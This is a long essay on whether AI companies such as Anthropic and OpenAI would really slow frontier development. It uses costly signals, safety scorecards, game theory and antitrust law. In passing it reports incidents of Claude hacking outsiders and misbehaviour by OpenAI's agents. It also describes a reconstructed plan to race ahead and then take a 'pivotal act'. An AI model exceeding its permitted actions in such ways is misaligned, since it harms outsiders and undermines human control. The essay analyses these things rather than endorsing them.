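In practice, signals only partly distinguish companies that would slow down from those that wouldn't, and Bayes' rule gives how much an observer's belief should change. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to slow down when doing so is expensive. Suppose also that 90 per cent of willing companies and 70 per cent of unwilling ones would publish a statement in favour of slowing down. After reading the statement, the observer should put the chance that the company is willing at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or 56 per cent. If the company instead did something expensive that 60 per cent of willing companies but only 10 per cent of unwilling ones would do, the chance would be 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86 per cent.

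| What the observer sees | Willing companies that do this | Unwilling companies that do this | Chance that the company is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| No statement | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| An expensive act | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| No expensive act | 40% | 90% | 31% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They do show that when nearly every willing company makes a statement, making one is weak evidence of willingness, and refusing can be stronger evidence against it. The results also depend on the starting estimate. An observer who began at 20 per cent would reach only 24 per cent after the statement and 60 per cent after the act. A second essay by the same chief executive adds much less evidence than the first, because whatever led him to write one probably led him to write the other.

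A company can be sincere in calling for a slowdown and still be unwilling to slow down at great expense, so evidence of its sincerity is only weak evidence that it would do so. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a third of sincere companies would slow down at great expense and no insincere company would. An observer who is 60 per cent sure that a company is sincere should then give it a 20 per cent chance of slowing down. If new evidence makes the observer 95 per cent sure, that chance rises to only about 32 per cent, and complete certainty would raise it only to a third.

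### Are the warnings marketing?

The most cynical explanation of the companies' warnings is that the companies don't believe what they say. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) describes three versions of this theory, all of which he thinks are clearly false. In one, the companies advertise their product by calling it frighteningly powerful. In another, they want to distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which the companies seek rules that keep smaller rivals out.

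He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to get more priority. Two of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began warning the public in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts.

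Some people also risked or gave up money to give the warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. These are costly signals in the strict sense, since a person who thought the danger was invented would have kept the money. But they are evidence only about the people who left, because the executives who stayed made no such sacrifice.

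Alexander's second argument is that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence at length with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which developers neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories form a coalition, which would eventually coordinate with an international body. In Hedley's account, which Alexander takes from the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

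The idea Amodei published in September 2026 is thus at least nine years old, and he can't have invented it to sell shares. But in that time he also helped found a company that joined the race he had feared and took the lead. His history is very good evidence that he is worried, but not that he would stop racing.

### The stock-market flotations

Alexander's evidence doesn't rule out a modest version of the marketing theory, in which executives may believe the danger is real but still choose when and how to mention it for commercial reasons. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* points out that Anthropic published its June essay days after confidentially filing to go public. In the month before, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI laboratory, at $965 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build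 itself without human involvement*). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the essay was "a genuine call to slow down". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought the big companies were all boarding a "hype train".

The timing would count for more if warnings clearly helped sell shares, but the evidence for that is mixed. In August the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had fed an American backlash against the industry, especially data centres, and urged him to be a more positive advocate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) describes a wider worry in the industry that such talk invites government crackdowns. Amodei answered that he had talked about benefits and risks in roughly equal measure. That an investor thinks the warnings are bad for business is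 some evidence against the theory that they are advertising.

Share prices don't settle the question either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on Monday 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, gives no reason for the rise. If investors were rewarding the delay, it cost the company less than it seemed to. But Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the essay appeared on Monday night. If so, the market had closed before investors could read it.

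Karpf makes a better argument because it doesn't depend on anyone lying. He grants that Amodei believes what he writes, which he won't grant to Altman or Musk, but says the concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Postponing the flotation would have been a costly signal of concern, and Anthropic didn't postpone it. That counts against the idea that Anthropic would slow down alone at great expense. It is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would keep an agreement with its rivals to slow down, because a company waiting for such an agreement would also want the money.

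Karpf also objects that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, for instance by making its rivals adopt the testing it already does. This makes the plan weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to slow down, because a company gives up little by supporting a rule it already follows. The rule may still be good, but Anthropic would support it whether or not it was willing to slow down.

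### Two lists of Anthropic's conduct

The lists of Anthropic's conduct that Calvin and Amodei drew up are more useful than guesses about motives. Calvin's has nine items. Four are about building faster:

- a team designing Anthropic's own chips;
- the $500 billion in deals for computing power;
- heavy internal spending on computing to speed up AI research;
- the share of Anthropic's AI development work that Claude "leads", now 26 per cent.

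Amodei replied that these deals were ordinary business and were made before his call for pacing. Both points are fair, and ordinary deals reveal little about whether a company would slow down. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did would still buy chips in the meantime, as would a company that would never slow down. New deals signed after September, or any sign that Anthropic had scaled back old ones, would reveal more.

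Two other items on Calvin's list are changes to Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop in version 3 of the RSP, and it was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside such a policy. Calvin says the framework has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary flexibility. They are the most informative items on the list, because a company that expected to keep a promise to stop would have had less reason to remove it. But a company might also remove a promise it had come to think was badly designed.

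The last three items are about what Anthropic told politicians and the public. It wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, and later backed away from the letter. After the White House accord on AI safety in September, it said that "you can't do safety from second place". It also circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled these better.

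In response, he listed choices that he says had strong safety benefits and were very costly commercially. Amodei also says in his November essay that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead.

| Choice | Cost to Anthropic | Bearing on a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political attacks when AI regulation was unpopular | Little, because SB 53 is mostly about transparency and protecting whistleblowers |
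| Strict filters on biological questions | Frustrated scientists, and rivals who advertise looser filters | None, because they restrict how people use a model |
| Keeping Mythos-class models from general release between February and June | By Amodei's estimate, much of a lead of several months | Some, though a delayed release need not delay research |
| Arguing in June that government should be able to block releases | Intense criticism | Some, because the power would apply to Anthropic too |
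| The clash with the US Department of War in February | Possible serious damage to the company | None, because it was not about the speed of development |
| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Friction with partners it depends on | They slow Chinese rivals, not Anthropic |
| Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China | Lost revenue | Little, because it limits who the customers are |
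| Long risk reports and model documentation | Staff time and bad publicity | Indirect, because they help outsiders check what the company does |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public-benefit fund | The value of the stock | None |

Some of these consequences were real. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 openly, and that Sacks accused it of regulatory capture for doing so. The law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is poorly suited to hurting start-ups.

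The list is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety. Only two of the nine items are much help in judging whether it will make sacrifices to slow down. The stronger evidence is the delay of Mythos, because Anthropic gave up some of the lead that slowing down would also put at risk. But a company with no wish to slow down might also have held back a model so good at hacking, if only to avoid blame for what customers did with it. The other item is Amodei's support for a government power to block releases. How much this reveals depends on how hard Anthropic works to get that power into law.

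Amodei treats spending on safety and staying ahead as parts of the same strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", and he doesn't claim that the list shows a wish to go slowly.

### The training delay as a signal

The six-week delay to pretraining is a better candidate than anything on Amodei's list because it holds back the start of a new model. Amodei says no incident prompted it. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company is also moving well over 100 people from building models to security, alignment and monitoring. It has postponed the general release of some frontier models and may extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

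Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the company gave up by pausing pretraining for six weeks. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader called Archimedes asked whether the pause was safety-washing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend the time and computing power on the later stages of their training anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause, now that Amodei had announced it so publicly. RogerDearnaley thought the transfer of researchers was itself a sacrifice.

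Archimedes has identified the most important fact, which is whether the gap fell at a natural break. If it did, a company unwilling to slow down could have announced it at almost no expense. If machines stood idle or did safety work that Anthropic would otherwise have put off, the delay was expensive. Embedded evaluators could check which happened from the company's records of computing use. The Associated Press story also mentions METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic was therefore slowing down from a much faster pace, though that doesn't make the delay insincere.

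Amodei suggests that the law should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. The two rules may not cover exactly the same models, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic will do without its rivals. It also fits Amodei's stated view that voluntary commitments aren't enough.

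OpenAI's pauses need the same scrutiny. They were probably expensive, but they followed misbehaviour by its own agents, which would have given even a company with no interest in a slowdown strong legal and political reasons to stop for a while. An unprompted delay of the same length would have been stronger evidence that OpenAI was willing to go slower.

### Scoring the companies' promises

Researchers have tried to replace such case-by-case judgements with scores. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on eight promises that AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting publicly on safety. The paper turns the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and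 answers them for each company using only what that company itself had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so some companies may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. The scores could also overstate the effect of the promises, because a company could earn a point for something it would have done anyway, and the White House had set up no way to monitor the difference.

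The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 request for a six-month pause, published more recent grades in the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They relied mostly on public documents, research and reporting, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They also used a survey that five of the companies completed. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Meta got a D+, and xAI (now SpaceXAI), DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

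In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the leading companies do fairly well at sharing information but badly at preparing for the most extreme dangers, the problem they say worries them most. The best grade for sharing information is a B+. The best grade for preparation, which the index calls "existential safety", is a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

The index has weaknesses. Four companies didn't answer the survey and three of them failed, so the grades partly measure willingness to talk to the institute. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, told AFP that the method didn't suit its way of working. The institute also campaigns against the race between the companies it evaluates, though outsiders assigned the grades.

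Both exercises help someone choosing a partner to compare companies' general safety practices, but neither measures whether a company would slow down. The index's closest evidence on that concerns promises to stop. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) reports the institute's view that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently weakened or dropped the "red lines" at which they had said they would halt development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, complained that the companies warn about superintelligence but keep racing towards it. A company can therefore get the best safety grade in the industry in the same year that it loosens its promise to stop.

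### "Stop us all, including me"

Statements also differ in how much they reveal. A company can say "AI is very risky" while raising money, because the statement leaves open whether the company is part of the problem or the solution. "Please stop every company, including mine" is much harder to say, because legislators might act on it, and investors and recruits would ask why they should back or join a business whose chief executive wants the law to close down its main line of work. Although such a call is still only talk, a leader who wanted to keep building would have more to lose by making it and so would avoid it, while one who was racing only because others were would have good reason to make it.

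People notice when a company's warning about AI doesn't include a call for a slowdown. On the day Amodei published his September essay, the US congressman Ro Khanna complained that, though long, it left out "what is most obvious", that self-improving AI must stop. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Khanna also asked Amodei for his estimate of the chance of doom. An official who hears a warning without a request to stop may reasonably conclude that the speaker doesn't quite mean it.

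A simpler explanation in Amodei's case is that he doesn't believe the sentence. He rejects a pause partly because he thinks companies can build AI safely. In his November essay he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends entirely on what Anthropic comes to believe, and outsiders can't check it. The missing sentence is therefore better evidence about his opinions than about his honesty. It suggests that he wants to move more slowly towards the same destination, whereas many people in the safety community want everyone to stop before reaching it.

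He is closer to saying "slow us all, including me". He wants a law that would block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, and it would apply to Anthropic. Asking for such a law is worth more than a warning, and putting it in a bill would be worth more still. Anthropic's draft bill from September contained no pacing rules. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said in a response quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that some ideas, including those on pacing, were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. That was a reasonable excuse in September, but it will get weaker the longer Anthropic lobbies Congress without asking for a limit that would bind its own next model.

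## Why a company that wants a slowdown may keep racing

Whether a sincere company keeps racing depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the industry's position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two partners in crime separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, so both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. But if the companies fear catastrophe enough, the prisoner's dilemma no longer describes their position, and a slowdown is easier to reach.

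### Two games with the same choices

Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to slow down or race. The payoffs in the table measure how good each outcome is for one of them, counting everything it cares about, including money, influence and human survival. The numbers are invented.

| This company | Its rival | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff if racing alone risks catastrophe |
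|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 3 |
| Slows | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Slows | 4 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, racing gives the company a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If the rival races, it gives 1 instead of 0. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had slowed down.

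A company can want a slowdown and keep racing without being greedy. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, writes that someone who fears AI might race anyway because they expect their own AI to be safer than a competitor's, or because they want to be the winner if everyone survives.

Now suppose the company fears that even racing alone could end in catastrophe, and that this fear cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. The company still does best to race if its rival races, but if the rival slows, it now does better to slow too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, although either could catch a hare alone. Each will go after the stag if he trusts the other to do the same.

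How much trust does the company need? Let p be the probability, in its estimate, that the rival will slow down.

- Slowing is worth 3p + 0(1 − p), which is 3p.
- Racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + p.

Slowing is better than racing when 3p is greater than 1 + p, which is when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. That is always one point more than the 3p from slowing, so racing scores higher however much the company trusts the other to slow.

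A half-loaf company in a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs enforcement. Even if it were certain that its rival would slow down, it would do better by racing, so an agreement won't last unless breaking it carries a penalty. A fine worth more than 1 point would be enough. Inspection could also work if each company is free to race once the other cheats. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating company with probability q, early enough that its rival races too and the cheating company gets 1 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3q on average, which is less than the 3 it would get by complying if q is above one third. Embedded evaluators could thus hold an agreement together even if they missed half of all cheating.

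In a stag hunt, the company needs good evidence that its rival will slow down too. Once it has that, it will keep the agreement without the threat of a fine, because racing while its rival slows down would leave it worse off. This evidence is harder to get when there are more companies. If the company is better off slowing down only when every rival does, it must think it more likely than not that all of them will. With four rivals who decide independently, each would have to be about 84 per cent likely to slow down.

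### Which game the companies are in

Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it alone, 60 per cent if the other country builds it first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the other country is certain to rush, you have a strong case for rushing too. But if it holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, and it's hard to see how winning could be worth that.

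The answer also depends on how bad it would be for the other side to win. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a world led by your side 1, a world led by the other side v, and a joint slowdown that avoids extinction (1 + v)/2, halfway between the last two. With Carlsmith's figures for extinction risk, the expected value of racing alone is 0.5, and that of slowing together is 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. If the rival slows, slowing is better when v is above about 0.11, so only someone who thinks a rival's victory is nearly as bad as extinction would race. If racing alone carried only a 10 per cent risk of extinction and a joint slowdown 2 per cent, v would have to be above about 0.84. Someone who thought a rival's victory even moderately worse than their own would then be in a prisoner's dilemma.

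These terms describe much of the disagreement about Anthropic. Amodei is confident that good choices can make the risks very small, and he is determined to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Those views put him close to a prisoner's dilemma with China, however sincerely he worries. He may be in a stag hunt with American rivals, unless he also thinks their victory would be terrible. The Week's *Anthropic* summarises a New York Times article by Jasmine Sun, who believes he does. She says he is convinced that survival depends on Anthropic reaching superintelligence before less responsible competitors, including OpenAI. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

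OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he also called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd once you grasp the stakes. Someone who believes this should see little value in racing while others slow down, and so should be looking for assurance that others will slow down too.

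That same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". In both games, racing is the best response to a rival that is certain to race. But his argument doesn't cover what America should do if China might slow down. Carlsmith warns that in a stag hunt, predictions that a rival will race can come true because people act on them. If each side announces that the other will obviously cheat, both will race, even if both would otherwise have kept an agreement.

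An actor who thinks the danger is imaginary fits neither game. Such an actor will race whatever others do and wouldn't want a joint slowdown even if enforcing it took no effort. Carlsmith considers this worse than either game. He also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which a second racer adds so much danger that a company would, by its own calculation, do best to slow down even when its rival races.

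### Staying in front and spending the lead later

A company that fears AI may still want to lead the race if its rivals are going to race anyway. The argument for leading, like the case for engagement, starts from the idea that somebody will build very powerful AI, so the most careful company should be in front. By this reasoning, the leader may also be able to slow down later, at the most dangerous stage, without letting anyone pass it.

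*Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a forum post, reconstructs this thinking from the outside. In this account, Anthropic's strategy begins with staying at the frontier so that it reliably has "a seat at the table" when governments and companies bargain over AI. The post attributes to the company several beliefs that make this sensible, including that aligning superintelligence is probably not that hard and that totalitarian regimes are reasonably likely to misuse AI if nobody prevents it. Someone who rejected the first belief would have much less reason to want a seat at the table.

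CA23 infers a bolder plan from what Anthropic has done. It has three stages:

1. Anthropic races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control.
2. It pauses and "burns" its lead, spending the time before rivals catch up on alignment research.
3. It completes the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gambles on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI.

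Anthropic hasn't published this as its strategy. But the second stage resembles the RSP's promise of a delay while Anthropic has a significant lead.

CA23 describes the plan as deeply flawed but gives it a serious defence. It argues that making the world permanently safe from AI is very hard, and that this is one of the few plans that go all the way to that goal. If the risk of misaligned AI turned out to be negligible, the plan might be the best available. CA23 also considers Anthropic's models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday ways people can already observe, which supports the claim that it matters who leads. Another argument is that people today aren't very moral, which could explain why Anthropic would want to gather power for itself. Readers who distrust concentrated power will probably count that against the plan.

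The most damaging objection is that the lead may be too short. CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month to use when the time comes. That is less than a twelfth of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped in September to gain, and Lifland thinks the work will need far longer. Even a three-month lead would be far too short by Amodei's standard.

Supporters of the plan can reply that a month will be worth more once AI does the research. Carlsmith agrees that automated alignment research would help a great deal, but points out that the time the AI systems had would still matter. The systems would have to make safety research twelve times faster to do a year's work in a month. People would also have to check the results and rely on models whose trustworthiness was in question.

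Building a lead also uses up some of the time it is supposed to provide, because each company pushes the others to go faster and all of them reach the dangerous stage sooner. Carlsmith observes that if everyone races to gain a lead that would let them slow down later, nobody may get much of one. A company also may not know how far ahead it is, because rivals keep their best models to themselves. In September, days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that it had a more powerful unreleased model. A company that judged its lead by released models could easily start its planned pause with no lead.

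### Influence from second place

A company doesn't have to be first for others to copy its good practices. Amodei concedes in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front, though less powerfully. A few weeks earlier, in the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, he had called the forces behind the race to the top "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. The two statements are compatible because several companies can be at the frontier at once. But even the stronger statement only supports staying close to the leader, not being the leader.

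Mowshowitz responds to the footnote by arguing that Anthropic could pursue the race to the top from second or joint first place. If he is right that Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, the extra influence from being first achieves very little.

A company in second place can still support laws, attract good researchers, and study models nearly as capable as the best. But it has no lead to use up by pausing later. So the case for being first, rather than near the front, depends heavily on that pause, and CA23's estimate suggests the pause would be short.

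A company that aims for second place may struggle to stay there. Customers and investors pay for the next generation of models, so a company that eases off may lose some of them. It could then fall to fourth or fifth, where it would have much less influence. This is a good reason for Anthropic to stay competitive, but not to extend its lead whenever it can. It would also be a weaker reason if the other companies were easing off too.

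### What one company's restraint can achieve

Carlsmith distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint by several actors. One actor can slow down until it has used up its lead, or it can drop out of the race, which means slowing or stopping even though others will pass it. He lists several reasons a company might drop out. It may think it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else would do it anyway. It may also hope to take a little pressure off the others, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. These reasons resemble the case for what Alexander calls SURA.

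A single company can slow down immediately, without a treaty or anyone's permission, and nobody has to create a powerful authority to enforce the slowdown. A company that dropped out of the race could also put more of its resources into safety research and share the results with everyone. But it would no longer be working at the frontier, and the companies still racing would go on creating the danger it had tried to avoid. A company with a lead could slow down without falling behind, but only until its competitors caught up.

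That is why Carlsmith also wants collective restraint, and he is comparatively hopeful about regulation within one country. He thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. It should also be illegal for the company to go ahead until a neutral outsider has certified that it meets clear standards. In terms of the two games, such a law would provide both enforcement and assurance.

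A slowdown by all the American companies would also give them more time than any of them could get by slowing down alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, the American companies could together spend several months on safety and still be ahead, while a company that slowed down alone might have weeks. But 12 months is only the bottom of the range that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Anything longer would need an understanding with China, and there is no world government to enforce one.

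Carlsmith worries most about two dangers of collective restraint. International controls could concentrate power over AI in very few hands, and badly designed ones could give authoritarian states an advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Carlsmith still thinks people should try hard to make a slowdown possible, because even limited or temporary success could help a lot, but he doesn't think the safety community should give up technical work to campaign for one.

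### Have the companies tried hard enough to coordinate?

In an online forum exchange, two commenters estimated the chance that Anthropic could have coordinated meaningfully with OpenAI and Google if it had really tried. One put it at 1 or 2 per cent, citing commercial pressure, competition law and the difficulty of bringing in companies such as Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. The other guessed "maybe 10%", thought this was worth an attempt, and proposed that Anthropic hire a team of top negotiators to work full-time on deals with other AI companies to slow the race. This commenter feared that Anthropic or another company would make a half-hearted effort and then give up. The first commenter agreed that hiring professional negotiators was a reasonable idea.

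Nobody measured these probabilities, but they suggest that the attempt is worth making even at the lower figure, because a negotiating team costs so little. A team of twenty people at $1 million each per year would cost $20 million a year, about 0.025 per cent of what Anthropic raised when it went public. If the attempt worked, the race would slow for everyone.

Some of these efforts are public. Altman told reporters in July that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped word the employees' letter. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter (Fortune, 2026), although Meta's leader was much less keen on a slowdown. In September, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust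 exemptions*). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law to pursue a coordinated slowdown.

This is more than the sceptic in the forum exchange expected. But Lehane was talking about safety, which can mean sharing information about attacks without anyone agreeing to build more slowly. Much of the rest consists of asking the government to act. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which offers little reassurance that it would slow down if Anthropic did.

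### What competition law allows

The companies have a partial excuse, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026) explains the problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause takes the form of a promise between competitors not to develop and sell products, so a court might treat it the same way.

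The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a company stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and so little legal risk.
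- If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact. But one company's failed test still holds back another's products.
- If the companies formally promise each other to pause, the risk is highest.

The features that would solve the two games thus carry the most legal risk. A binding commitment, notice of failed tests, verification and penalties all make cheating less attractive, but they also help a prosecutor prove that competitors made an agreement. Arguing that the agreement protects the public might not be a successful defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks courts might be more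 lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by tests, since the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

The officials who enforce antitrust law have been unsympathetic to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together. Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department said existing law leaves room for work on safety and any frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Officials have also said since 2014 that competitors may generally share technical information about cyber threats.

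Those reassurances don't clearly cover a slowdown. Mondaq notes that the 2014 policy doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing protections for joint research are only partial. Lehane and Amodei may therefore both be right about the law. Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google need no waiver to talk about safety, which is probably true. Amodei wants a narrow waiver, and he has good reason to ask for one if he is seeking an agreement about speed.

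The law still allows each company to slow down by itself, publish the conditions under which it would slow further, and admit inspectors. Companies can also take a written plan to the Justice Department, which has a procedure for reviewing proposed business conduct in advance, or lobby for a statute. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring with each other, but thinks one is unlikely in the near term.

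### Working to change the game

So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, isn't sure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you expect to do it more safely than the competition. But So8res is confident that anyone who does this has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances". Duty aside, the company in both games gets 3 if everyone slows and 1 if everyone races, so it has its own reason to seek whatever would make a joint slowdown possible. If it says the race leaves it no choice and then does nothing about the race, either it thinks trying is hopeless or it doesn't value a joint slowdown as much as it claims.

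A company stuck in a dilemma should visibly work to change the conditions that keep it racing. If it needs enforcement, it should lobby for limits that would bind its own next model. If it needs assurance, it should set out which rivals would have to slow down, by how much and who would check, and offer to sign first. It should also be frank about the danger, because a rival that comes to share its fear will see less to gain from racing alone. So8res complains that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation.

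Under this test, a company doesn't fail just by releasing new models, since in both games it would do so while its rivals race. Opposing the means of enforcement counts much more heavily against it. Anthropic partly passes, because it has begun working with embedded evaluators and Amodei now proposes a legal speed limit, although the company's September draft bill contained no such limit. OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators and has joined the talks on safety. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses it of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If he is right, OpenAI has been lobbying against the kind of checking that would let it trust its rivals to slow down.

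## How cooperation is supposed to change a company

People who cooperate with an AI company hope to influence its decisions while the race goes on. They may join its staff, sit on its board, help good practices spread from one company to another, or test its models from outside. To judge whether this works, it helps to look for decisions that cooperation changed, since a company that welcomes safety researchers and behaves fairly well might have behaved just as well without them.

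### Safety-minded staff

Safety researchers inside a company choose what to study, build tests for new models and can object before a decision is final. If they succeed, the company adds stronger safeguards, spends more computing power on safety or holds back a release.

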